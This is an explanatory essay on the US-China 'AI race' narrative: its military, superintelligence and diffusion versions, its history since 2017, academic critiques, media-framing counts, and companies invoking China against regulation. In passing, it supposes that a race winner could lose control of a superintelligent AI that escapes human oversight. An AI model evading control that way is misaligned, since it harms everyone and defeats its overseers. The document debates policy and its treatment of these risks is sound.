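# The AI race narrative and the charge that it serves the companies that promote it

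## What is the AI race narrative, and what do its critics claim?

The AI race narrative is the claim that countries, above all the United States and China, are competing over artificial intelligence, that one side will win, and that the rival must not be the one to win. American officials, technology executives and defence analysts have made this claim since 2017, and have used it to argue for policies as different as cutting off chip sales to China and blocking US state laws on AI. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh published an academic criticism of the narrative in 2018, and China specialists and campaign groups have since criticised it too. In much of the debate, people are arguing about different things, because "the AI race" can refer to at least three contests.

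### Three contests under one name

In the military version of the narrative, the United States and China are in an arms race, meaning that each is building up its forces faster because of the other. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (Heeks and He, 2024) reviews the literature on this idea and finds material on both sides. China's army has shifted towards what its strategists call "intelligentized warfare", and the US Department of Defense adopted a strategy in 2023 that aims at "decisive superiority on the battlefield". This evidence doesn't depend on forecasts about future machines. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026) describes how the Pentagon's Maven Smart System helped planners select more than 1,000 Iranian targets within 24 hours in February 2026. But military use alone doesn't establish that there is an arms race, because each side would also have to be building faster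 in response to the other.

A more dramatic version concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people, and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. In this version, the first to build such AI wins the race and gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in 2014. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* quotes him as describing advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, put the proponents' case in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024): "In the race to AGI, the free world's very survival will be at stake."

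*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls this the dominance doctrine and lays out its steps. At some point, AI systems do most of the research on building better AI systems. Progress then compounds, so even a small lead grows. The leader applies its better systems to weapons, cyberattack and missile defence until it can disarm its opponents cheaply and at little risk to itself. Throughout, its operators keep the superintelligence under their control. Any of these steps could fail. One contributor to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, accepts that superintelligence may arrive and doubts only that the leader would keep its advantage. The contributor argues that Chinese laboratories would probably follow closely, and that the United States could not keep a monopoly, just as it could not keep one on the atom bomb.

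A diffusion race is a contest over whose AI products and chips the world adopts, rather than who builds the most capable model first. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) compares the diffusion race to a marathon and the capability race to a sprint. "Race" may not be the right word for the marathon. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* treats the competition as one in which several winners can coexist, and people ordinarily call a contest with several winners and no finish a market.

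### From 2017 to the present

On 20 July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The Council described AI as "a new focus of international competition." Its goals were for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, reach a world-leading level in some technologies by 2025, and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017).

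The plan can be read as an industrial policy at least as plausibly as a declaration of a race. Americans looking for such a declaration could point to the Council's language about seizing the "strategic initiative" and building a "first-mover advantage". But the Council also conceded that China lagged behind developed countries in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and it gave a good deal of space to pensions, medical care and an ageing population.

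Six weeks later, the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, told students that whoever leads in AI "will be the ruler of the world". The political scientist Michael Horowitz credited Putin with moving AI to the forefront of international politics in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). The Associated Press reported in *Putin* (2017) that he also called a monopoly "strongly undesirable" and said Russia would share its know-how.

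*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, dates American fears of losing to China to that year. It describes how the dominant version of the narrative then changed with the presidency. Under Joe Biden it was the race to AGI. In October 2022 his administration imposed sweeping export controls, which restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Such chips supply most of the computing power, or compute, that developers need to train and run AI models. The following month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and senior officials grew more concerned that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that the first country to build it would dominate for good. On those assumptions, restricting a rival's access to chips could decide the race. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress,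 went further and recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

The Trump administration kept the race narrative but changed what counts as winning. Its AI adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and David Sacks, then the White House "AI czar", said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". If that is the goal, selling chips to China may count as a gain, because it keeps Chinese developers on American hardware. The race narrative has thus been used to support both withholding chips and selling them. The administration has since let Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) take this as a sign that Washington itself has not raced consistently.

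In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration pursued dominance mainly through adoption but still compared the task to winning the space race. Contributors to Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, have pointed out that AI has no endpoint comparable to planting a flag on the Moon. President Trump's September 2026 slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", is general enough to fit any version of the race narrative.

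The race narrative also entered the US debate over preemption, in which a federal law or order overrides or blocks state laws on the same subject. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, and proponents warned that the country would lose to China without it. The moratorium did not become law. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) treats the moratorium as the high point of the "Regulation Sacrifice", his term for the belief that a country must give up AI safety rules to stay ahead of its rivals.

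Scholars call this kind of argument securitisation, which means presenting an issue as a security threat so that exceptional measures seem justified. The term applies whether or not the threat is real. Heeks and He found writers who think the military uses of AI justify treating it as a security threat.

### Three charges

Critics charge that the narrative is false, harmful, and self-serving. Heeks and He found close equivalents of all three charges in the literature by 2024, often in the same works, and it is easy to move from one charge to another without noticing.

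Critics who call the narrative false dispute its claims about what China is capable of, what it is trying to do, and whether the first to build AGI would dominate. Several of the works that Heeks and He reviewed argued that China was too far behind to be a threat, and one cited a count of 61 notable machine learning models from the United States against 15 from China. That argument has since become weaker. Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. Recent critics mostly argue instead that Beijing is not trying to reach superintelligence first, which could be true even if Chinese systems are nearly as good as American ones.

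Critics say that race talk does harm by weakening regulation, pushing frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable AI models of their time) to hurry their safety work, and making international agreement harder. Critics also say that the narrative is self-serving, because the people and firms who promote it gain contracts, investment or lighter rules.

Aschenbrenner's case shows why these claims need separate evidence. Shortly after he published his warning about China, he launched a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. Transformer puts its assets at more than $1.5 billion. He may be entirely sincere, and he may be right about superintelligence, in which case he has profited from a true warning. The warning could still do harm, because a Chinese official who reads that America means to win a decisive military advantage has a new reason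 to want one too.

One critic, Abiri, leaves aside whether the race metaphor is apt and accepts that AI poses real national security problems. He asks only whether deregulation would solve them, and argues that it would make them worse even if China were racing as fast as it could. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that some promoters of the race narrative probably believe what they say, while others may be deliberately exaggerating the threat.

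The charges are logically separate, but events can link them. In a security dilemma, one state's steps to protect itself make others feel threatened and respond in kind. Suppose that China is not racing towards superintelligence today. If the United States acts as though it is, Beijing may decide that it has to start, which would make the false narrative true. Rendall and colleagues warn of this outcome. Evidence about China's conduct can therefore become outdated, and a critic who was right in 2025 could be wrong a few years later, partly because the criticism was ignored.

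### Who the critics are, and where they part

AI safety researchers, who study how to keep advanced AI under human control, fear a race because they take AGI seriously. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts whose combined estimate gave AI a 50 per cent chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and they add that many now expect AGI within a decade. They see three dangers in a race: the United States might lose, the rivals might start a war by accident, or the winner might lose control of the AI it has built, which would harm everyone.

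These researchers doubt that the race has started. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) grant that the rhetoric has moved toward a race to AGI but do not think one is under way. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the narrative of a race to decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction". Yet in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he finds it plausible that a leading country could one day make its advantage permanent. For him, the fiction is the account of what China is doing now. Concern about safety does not always lead people to oppose racing. Aschenbrenner wanted an American lead partly so that the country could use some of it to make superintelligence safe.

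China specialists, including Graham Webster and Paul Triolo, two of the translators of the 2017 plan, base their criticism on Chinese documents and institutions. In *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025), Triolo attacks the "zero-sum, winner-takes-all paradigm" that he thinks has taken hold in Washington. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, in *China is running multiple AI races* (2026), describes the United States as "obsessed" with AGI. Specialists can make this case without predicting when AGI will arrive, but it leaves open how Beijing would react if AGI began to look close.

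Political-economy scholars and civil-society groups ask who gains money and power from the race narrative. In 2023 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, published a timeline of how firms had used arms-race rhetoric against antitrust, privacy and accountability rules. Some of these critics distrust talk of superintelligence as much as talk of China. *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, published in Noema, contrasts the "actual" suffering that automated systems cause today with a superintelligence that "remains theoretical", and objects that governments increasingly design their rules around the theoretical danger.

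The critics openly disagree with the safety researchers, and may suspect them of advertising the industry's product by warning about it. Rendall and colleagues reply that many leading scientists from outside the industry signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Recent evidence favours the safety researchers at least on the pace of progress, since AI coding agents already do important work in AI engineering. Fast progress does not, however, establish whether superintelligence would escape control. The disagreement matters in practice because the two camps want different laws. The safety researchers want international safety measures for the most powerful systems, while the critics want labour protection and limits on algorithmic surveillance.

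Some critics of the race metaphor don't belong in these groups. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, for example, argues that the United States is in at least five races with China, and that the race for AGI, which it leads, may be the one it needs to worry about least. Späth uses the subtitle "The Race That Isn't One" to mean that smaller states should stop trying to build the best models, but he writes that AI is "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China.

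## What did the first academic critics argue?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who each ran a research centre at the University of Cambridge, finished their paper on talk of an AI race in November 2017, four months after China's State Council released its AI plan. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) examined what such talk might bring about, whether or not it was accurate. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted that industry laboratories were competing for a small pool of talented researchers, and that states such as China had announced ambitious goals.

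### From race talk to a winner

The first academic critics began by arguing that talk of an AI race could do harm even if nobody was racing. A society needs time and input from many people to decide how to use a powerful technology, and warnings that a rival is about to win make taking that time look irresponsible. The warnings could also become true, because they give each country a reason to start racing.

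The worry about a self-fulfilling race persists in a 2026 anthology from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, whose contributors include the strategist Lawrence Freedman and the former Japanese foreign minister Kono Taro. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports that the contributors think the framing is powerful mainly because it can become self-fulfilling, and only secondly because it may be accurate. This claim is hard to test. If China does begin to race towards AGI, American rhetoric will be one possible cause, alongside American chip controls and clear evidence that AGI is within reach.

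Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh expected developers in an actual race to cut corners on safety and governance, because a rival might overtake them while they spent time on testing. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman had already modelled such a race mathematically in 2016. A race also raises the risk of conflict, because a state that expects its rival to gain a permanent lead may sabotage or attack that rival while it still can.

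Finally, winning the race could itself be dangerous, because a decisive lead would concentrate power in whichever group held it, and a government that looks trustworthy today may have very different leaders in ten years. This partly answers people like Aschenbrenner, who treat an American victory as the safe outcome. He can still reply that if somebody is going to win, it had better be a democracy, but that reply assumes the race is unavoidable, and Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh did not think it was.

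They addressed part of the paper to AI researchers, who they thought could help reduce these risks. Researchers are well placed to do so because every country that wants to race needs their labour. The paper also looked for other ways to describe the rush to develop powerful AI that would encourage collaboration and responsible progress. Later writers took up this part of the argument. Pascal and Hwang (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Isn’t an Arms Race*, recommended a practical mix of competition and cooperation with China, after the presidential candidate Andrew Yang had said in a televised debate that the United States was losing the AI arms race. In 2021, Kimberly Houser and Anjanette Raymond argued for investment and international cooperation in place of the race narrative. Better descriptions may help, but they don't change what each government stands to gain from being ahead.

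### Does AI meet the definition of an arms race?

Much of the criticism that came next was about the term "AI arms race". In *Beyond The AI Arms Race*, a November 2018 essay in Foreign Affairs, Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding noted that a Google search for the term gave fewer than 300 results before 2016 and more than 50,000 by late 2018.

Zwetsloot and his co-authors criticize zero-sum thinking, the assumption that one country's gain must be the other's loss, but they never define an arms race. Most of their essay reviews *AI Superpowers*, a book in which the investor Kai-Fu Lee predicted that China would match or overtake the United States in developing and deploying AI. Lee compared China's data to Saudi Arabia's oil. The reviewers object that, unlike oil, which is useful for almost anything, a data set mostly helps answer questions about that data, so records of what Chinese consumers read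 will do little for the military balance. They also doubt that Chinese state plans achieve their goals, and point to a $150 billion semiconductor fund that had invested only $12 billion in four years.

The reviewers would find it harder to accuse Lee of exaggeration today, because Chinese developers have come much closer to American ones since 2018. But their advice did not depend on China being weak. They wanted the United States to fund basic research and stop illicit technology transfer, and they warned that a Cold War mindset could lead the country to deploy accident-prone weapons too soon.

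Peter Asaro's law journal article *What is an 'Artificial Intelligence Arms Race' Anyway?* (2019) examined the definition of an AI arms race. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made the fullest attempt to apply a definition in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He began by observing that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon, more like electricity or the internal combustion engine than a missile. Militaries can still put it into weapons, so he also needed a test for whether they were racing to do so.

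He took one from the political scientist Michael Wallace, who in 1979 defined an arms race as "simultaneous abnormal rates of growth in the military outlays of two or more nations". Wallace added some conditions:

- The growth has to come from the military rivalry itself and not from domestic causes.
- The countries' foreign and defence policies must depend heavily on each other.
- Their capabilities must be roughly comparable.

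He also quantified "abnormal". Defence budgets had historically grown by 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, but in an arms race they grow by more than 10 per cent, and sometimes by 20 to 25 per cent.

Scharre thought the United States and China arguably met the conditions about interdependence and comparable strength, but failed the one about spending. Bloomberg Government had estimated that the US Department of Defense spent $5 billion on AI research and development in the 2020 fiscal year, about 0.7 per cent of a budget of more than $700 billion.

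That figure is a share of a single year's budget, but Wallace's test is about growth. A $700 billion budget grows by $35 billion at the normal rate of 5 per cent and by $70 billion at the arms-race rate of 10 per cent. For AI alone to make up the difference, AI spending would have had to jump from $5 billion to about $40 billion in one year. Nothing like that was happening in 2020, so by Wallace's definition Scharre's verdict on the American budget was right by a wide margin.

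Scharre's conclusion is narrower than his article's title suggests. He gives no figure for China, and he acknowledges that nobody can count AI systems as they count ships or ballistic missiles. Some scholars define arms races without a numerical threshold. Software also costs much less than aircraft carriers, so two armies could reorganise around AI in response to each other without their total budgets growing abnormally. The figures are also six years old, so a claim that there is no arms race today would require repeating the test with current spending on both sides.

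Scharre argued that private investment in AI, which is far larger than military investment, undermines the arms race metaphor because most of that money does not go into weapons. *AI and Arms Races*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, makes the same point about the leading companies. It adds that there are so many possible measures of an AI race that a careful selection "can present whatever story one wants". The separation between commercial and military AI may not last, since Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, has ordered that AI be integrated into a variety of military systems.

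Under Wallace's condition about domestic causes, even abnormal growth in military AI budgets would not count as an arms race if it happened because companies had lobbied for contracts. Evidence that commercial interests drive the spending therefore weakens the case for calling it an arms race.

Scharre thought that being ahead in AI mattered, and he compared AI with industrialisation. Between 1830 and 1890 Britain and Germany more than doubled their national product per head, while that of Russia, which industrialised late, grew by only 7 per cent. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 per cent of the world's land surface. He expected early adopters of AI to gain in a similar way, mainly through civilian productivity. A believer in the diffusion race could accept nearly all of this. Little in the article counts against a race to superintelligence, because one country could build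 superintelligence without defence budgets first growing abnormally.

German researchers have looked for a better term than "arms race". Diehl and Lambach (2022), in *(K)ein „AI Arms Race“?*, agreed that competition over AI is not a classic arms race, but found it clearly visible in the strategies of the United States, China and the European Union. They then joined Stefka Schmid and Christian Reuter to study how the same powers approach AI. The resulting paper, *Arms Race or Innovation Race?* (2025), places AI competition between the two. It found that governments present AI as a key to national prosperity and treat innovation as a contribution to national security, and that they mix economic and security interests with a desire for status. Governments have opportunities to cooperate across borders but rarely use them.

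Schmid, Diehl and Reuter (2025), in *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“* ("The dangerous image of the 'AI arms race'"), propose the term "geopolitical innovation race". This is probably more accurate than "arms race" or "market". It also weakens Scharre's argument a little, because if governments regard civilian innovation as a security matter, one cannot set aside private investment simply because it isn't buying weapons. But the new term keeps the word "race", so much of what worried Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh remains.

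### Unsafe weapons without an arms race

Scharre was still concerned about military AI. He thought "security dilemma" described the situation better than "race", and that this dilemma could leave every state worse off even if no state's budget grew.

One danger is speed, because machines react faster than people. An army that automates more of its decisions gains an edge, and its rivals then have to automate too. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, asked in 2016 how the United States should respond if its competitors' machines made decisions faster, "even if they're bad". If each side keeps adjusting to the other, wars could escalate before any leader can stop them. Scharre compared this with financial markets, where high-speed trading has contributed to sudden crashes. Regulators responded with rules that halt trading automatically when prices move too fast, but no regulator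 can impose such a pause on states.

The other danger is that militaries will field AI systems before testing them properly. Scharre's main example, from outside AI, is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. It crashed four times during development, killing 30 service members. Under time pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic hazard that later caused a crash in April 2000, killing 19 people.

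The Osprey is good evidence that militaries skip tests when they are in a hurry. It is weaker evidence that foreign rivals cause the hurry, because the programme's manager blamed a funding deadline. Scharre's argument depends on fear of a competitor affecting a military in the same way as fear of losing its budget. That seems likely enough, but he had no military AI accident to demonstrate it. He also recognised an opposing pressure, since commanders want weapons that work and that they can control.

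In an earlier essay in Foreign Affairs (2019), Scharre argued that the real danger for each country was the perception of a race, not falling behind. By 2021 he was advising states to invest in testing, tell each other they were doing so, and stop claiming that there is an AI arms race, because such claims encourage others to take shortcuts. He did not ask the United States to stop competing.

American policy has since moved away from this advice. Lawfare quotes Hegseth saying that military AI "is going to be a race" and that "speed wins". He also said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not reliably do what people intend. Scharre feared this trade-off, and Hegseth presents it as deliberate policy.

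### Race talk and ethics guidelines

Thilo Hagendorff, an ethicist then at the University of Tübingen, compared 21 of the main AI ethics guidelines from governments, companies and scientists in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019). He concluded that the guidelines mostly don't affect what developers do. Only about a third of them discussed military uses or an AI arms race in any detail.

Building on Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, he argued that a race turns ethical considerations into "impediments" that people want to be rid of. He also described a psychological effect in which people who think of AI development as a contest between national teams come to see the other team's researchers as enemies and become less willing to talk to them or share safety precautions. He thought this would happen whether the race was "a mere narrative or a harsh reality".

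Some of Hagendorff's evidence makes the first of these claims less alarming. He cites an experiment in which researchers asked 63 students and 105 professional software developers to make a series of ethical decisions, and showed some participants the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body. Seeing the code made no measurable difference to their choices. If ethics codes have so little effect, race talk cannot be weakening them much. Hagendorff mostly blames ordinary commercial pressure, which would exist even without competition from China.

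The argument is more convincing when it concerns governments and binding rules. According to an essay published by Chatham House (2023), a British think tank, "race" may be an acceptable turn of phrase while a government is drafting its strategy, but it will probably cause trouble once the government has to put ethical safeguards into practice. States might sidestep some principles if they think an advantage is urgent enough. Or they might come to value the principles only as a way of getting ahead, and would then keep them only as long as they seemed to help.

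Neither Hagendorff nor Scharre based his argument on superintelligence, so one can accept their warnings about haste and hostility without holding any view on AGI. Scharre told readers in 2019 that they need not fear a robot uprising, and Hagendorff wrote that "real" experts generally found the idea of human-level AI rather absurd. Hagendorff's remark is harder to defend now, given what surveyed experts expect.

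### Counting race language

Most of these writers took it for granted that race language was everywhere. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, tried to count it. CSET's *Mainframes* (2020) searched more than 4,000 articles published by Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs from 2012 to 2019. It looked for what it called the competition frame, meaning any description of AI development as a race between two or more actors, whether governments or companies. It then sorted each use by whether it was meant to explain the state of the world, motivate a change, or criticise the frame itself.

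Most uses of the race frame were explanations, but a growing share aimed to motivate or criticise. The Americans who most often used it to motivate others came from the technology sector, the Senate and the Department of Defense. Outside the United States, those who did so came mainly from the French and Russian governments.

*Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), a second and much larger study, drew on 7.9 million articles from 325 US news sources, of which 125,567 mentioned AI. The researchers searched these for words such as "arms race", "Sputnik", "battle" and "rivalry" close to a mention of AI, and compared the results with those for three other common ways of writing about AI.

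| Frame | Uses, 2012–2020 | Uses in 2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition (AI as a race) | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% |
| World without work (AI replaces human labour) | 688 | 301 | 0.5% |
| Economic gold rush (AI creates great wealth) | 670 | 337 | 0.6% |
| Killer robots (weapons that choose their own targets) | 480 | 96 | 0.2% |

Race language was clearly the most common of the four frames, and in 2020 it appeared about as often as the other three combined. It was still rare, since only 2.6 per cent of the articles that mentioned AI used any of the four. Many of the rest were routine business news.

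In both studies, race language peaked as a share of AI coverage in 2015, two years before China's plan and Putin's remark, so neither can have caused the peak. That year, AI and robotics researchers published an open letter against autonomous weapons, writing that the key question was "whether to start a global AI arms race or to prevent it from starting". Some of the people who helped spread the phrase "AI arms race" were trying to prevent one, and Scharre notes that critics of military AI have used it as freely as supporters have.

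In the 2021 figures, PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, which distribute press releases, account for 509 of the 1,702 uses of the competition frame, or about 30 per cent. This does not show that companies were promoting the idea of a race with China, because the search also picked up ordinary business rivalry. A press release about a firm's AI giving it a strategic advantage over its competitors would count, and the organisation that appeared most often in these articles was Google. The data also stop in 2020, before the chip controls and ChatGPT, so they cannot show how common talk of a race with China is now.

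### Who charged self-interest?

Very few of the first academic critics argued that the AI race narrative serves the companies that promote it. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that the narrative was dangerous but did not accuse anyone of profiting from it. Their paper shared the best paper award at its conference. The Partnership on AI, a body that brings together leading AI firms, sponsored the prize, according to *Best Paper Award*, a notice from Ó hÉigeartaigh's research centre, CSER. This suggests that AI companies could tolerate the criticism as it stood in 2018.

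Zwetsloot and his co-authors argued that the race narrative was mistaken as well as dangerous, but they did not accuse Lee of self-interest, though they had an obvious opportunity to do so. Lee had founded one of the largest venture capital firms in China, and a book predicting success for Chinese AI could benefit someone who invests in it. The reviewers mentioned the firm only as a reason to take Lee's knowledge seriously. They attributed his overestimates to eagerness to correct people who underestimated China.

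Their essay also shows that the technology industry was divided over the race narrative. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google's parent company Alphabet, predicted in 2017 that China would surpass the United States in AI by 2025. But the president of the Information Technology Industry Council, which lobbies for technology companies, told Politico that fears of a Chinese edge were "grounded in hysteria". His dismissal of those fears complicates the argument that the industry invented the race narrative.

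Scharre comes near the question of motive when he asks why American officials said so little about the risks of military AI. He attributes this to bureaucracy, since officials trying to push a new technology through a slow department do not want to call it immature.

Hagendorff's charge that companies act in their own interest concerned their voluntary ethics guidelines rather than the AI race. He argued that firms publish these guidelines partly to persuade legislators that binding laws are unnecessary, and he named the Partnership on AI as an example. Critics later said much the same about race talk. *Against the new space race*, an essay on comparisons between AI and the Moon landings, comes closer to that charge. It criticises such comparisons for favouring narrow, short-term economic interests over wider social needs and for adding to pressure on governments to regulate less, but it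 does not address the motives of those who make them.

In 2023, the AI Now Institute directly accused technology companies of promoting an AI race narrative that serves their own interests. Ó hÉigeartaigh has since co-authored research on the question, which underlies much of Transformer's account of how Silicon Valley promoted the race with China.

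## Who has promoted the narrative, and what did they ask for?

*When the Chips are Down* (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim, examines the technology industry's part in the race narrative. The journal Cambridge Forum on Technology and Global Affairs has accepted it. Liu presents the main cases in the companion article in Transformer, quoting advertisements, company submissions and testimony to Congress from 2017 onwards.

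Liu divides the history into phases. From 2017, companies invoked China to fend off regulation and sell AI to the military. Under Biden, a group of technology leaders, foundations and think tanks argued for keeping advanced chips out of China. Under Trump, companies have argued for fewer rules and, in some cases, for selling American technology as widely as possible. Liu thinks some of these people are true believers with legitimate concerns, while others want contracts, looser regulation or a return on their investments.

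Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, told Liu that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". If she is right, anyone with a request has a reason to mention China, whether or not they believe in the race. A company that wanted lighter regulation would have asked for it anyway, and Liu's examples of companies mentioning China can't show how much the mention helped.

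Liu also discloses that Transformer's main funder is Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving. The same foundation funded two of the think tanks that Liu names as influences on Biden's policy. Hashim is Transformer's editor. The writers name the foundation even though these ties would give them a reason to go easy on it.

Most of the cases below come from Transformer.

| Speaker | Claim about China | Request | What followed |
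|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman of OpenAI, to US intelligence officials, 2017 | China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Billions of dollars in government funding | No reported funding |
| Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, to the Senate, 2018 | Chinese technology companies were "a real strategic and competitive threat" | Freedom to innovate in areas such as facial recognition | Still no general federal privacy law in 2023 |
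| National Security Commission on AI, 2021 | The United States would probably lose its lead within a decade unless it acted | Five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, more research money, tighter controls on chipmaking equipment | Export controls in October 2022 and a larger Pentagon AI budget |
| Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, to a House subcommittee, 2023 | China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI | More Pentagon spending on AI | A $249 million Pentagon deal, dating from 2022 |
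| Alex Karp of Palantir | Either "we own AI" or China and Russia will | More Pentagon spending on AI | Defence contracts worth up to $10 billion |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, in an essay, 2024 | The Chinese Communist Party would wake up to AGI | A trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power supply | His own hedge fund, with more than $1.5 billion |
| OpenAI, in a submission to the White House, March 2025 | Chinese "autocratic, authoritarian AI" must not prevail | Faster data centre construction, more government use of AI, looser copyright rules | An AI Action Plan that favoured the first two |

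The last column shows what came afterwards, but the speaker's statements didn't always cause it. Wang testified in July 2023, according to the AI Now Institute's timeline of race rhetoric, *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race*. Scale AI already had its Pentagon deal by then, so his testimony can't have won it, though as a contractor he had an interest in a bigger budget. Palantir's $10 billion is the most the government could pay under the company's contracts.

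Altman seems to have gained nothing from his 2017 pitch, but his case is the most damaging. The New Yorker reported that one official later concluded that the story of a Chinese Manhattan Project "was just being used as a sales pitch". This is only one official's opinion of another person's motives, but in the other cases no listener came away thinking that the speaker had used China as a pretext.

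### China as an argument against regulation

Zuckerberg testified after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained data on millions of Facebook users. He told senators that if the United States held its companies back on technologies like facial recognition, they would "fall behind Chinese competitors". Two years earlier, he had jogged through Tiananmen Square while Facebook was trying to win over the Chinese government.

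The AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023) quotes Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a Senate hearing, which an Associated Press photographer captured. If a senator asked about breaking up Facebook, Zuckerberg planned to answer that American technology companies were a "key asset for America" and that a "break up strengthens Chinese companies". The notes show that he had prepared this argument as a defence against antitrust action (legal measures to limit monopolies), but not that he disbelieved it. Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, made the same argument publicly in 2019, when she said that Chinese companies were "not going to be broken up".

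Lobbyists developed the argument in 2021, when the House of Representatives was considering several antitrust bills. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook, published a white paper arguing that the bills endangered national security. The association objected, for example, that one bill would restrict acquisitions by American platforms but not by their foreign rivals, and that another would require the platforms to share data with other organisations, some of them foreign.

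Twelve former security officials made a similar case in a public letter that September. A week later, Politico reported that all twelve had ties to organisations linked to or funded by large technology companies. A former intelligence chief can sincerely believe that antitrust law helps China while advising a group that Google funds. But readers of the letter would have wanted to know about these ties, which came out only through journalists' reporting.

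A vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce raised the same objection to a proposed federal privacy act, arguing that it could make American companies less competitive while the country was "in a global race with China". AI Now replied that such arguments wrongly implied that China left its companies unregulated. The Chinese government had passed a growing number of data protection laws and moved towards tougher antitrust enforcement against the country's largest companies, including Alibaba and Tencent.

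The reply is stronger on privacy than on antitrust. Tougher antitrust enforcement doesn't necessarily mean breaking companies up, so Sandberg's prediction may still have been literally correct. Even on privacy, AI Now acknowledged that Chinese laws are not necessarily sufficient or well enforced.

By 2023 some opponents of regulation were describing China in nearly the opposite way. That April, Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, argued against a pause in AI development. According to the AI Now Institute, he pointed out that Beijing required generative models to display "socialist characteristics" and worried that such constraints might become the global standard. Zuckerberg argued that American companies should be free of restrictions because Chinese companies have so few, while Sankar argued that American companies should keep going because Chinese companies have so many.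 Both could be right about different rules, but since they reached similar conclusions from such different descriptions of China, those conclusions can't depend very closely on either description.

AI Now co-founder Meredith Whittaker, who had worked at Google, called the China argument "a really convenient narrative". She said it draws on nationalism and old fears of communism, and implies that pausing to consider ethics would get in the way of winning.

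Politicians did not always need persuading. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Congress's Oversight of AI hearings in 2023 and 2024, identifies a theme of "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies are doing necessary work by building technology that promotes the country's values and interests. Altman linked lightly regulated AI to American values by talking about small businesses, although the largest technology companies routinely buy AI start-ups or hire away their founders. But Senator Chris Coons also asked how the country could promote AI that strengthens "open markets, open societies, and democracy". Another speaker cited China as an example of regulation to avoid.

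Both parties still talk this way. Abiri quotes a House Republican who told a hearing, "we are in an arms race with China for artificial intelligence." He finds that Democrats share the goal of keeping China from dominating AI but argue that well-designed safeguards would help the United States lead. The Biden administration rejected the companies' version of the argument in its 2021 order on competition, declaring that the answer to foreign monopolies was not "the tolerance of domestic monopolization". So people can accept that America must stay ahead of China without supporting what the companies wanted.

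In 2024, California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test powerful AI models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to contact their representatives and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen had already written, in an essay against AI safety regulation, that the "single greatest risk of AI" was Chinese global dominance.

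Supporters of a moratorium on state AI laws used the same language in their 2025 campaign. Homeland Security News Wire's *The AI Race Isn't Real* quotes the leader of a technology trade organisation who called the moratorium "important in the race against China". A technology lobbyist said that a "fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down". Advertisements for the moratorium used the line "we can't let China get the upper hand."

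### The defence companies and the security commission

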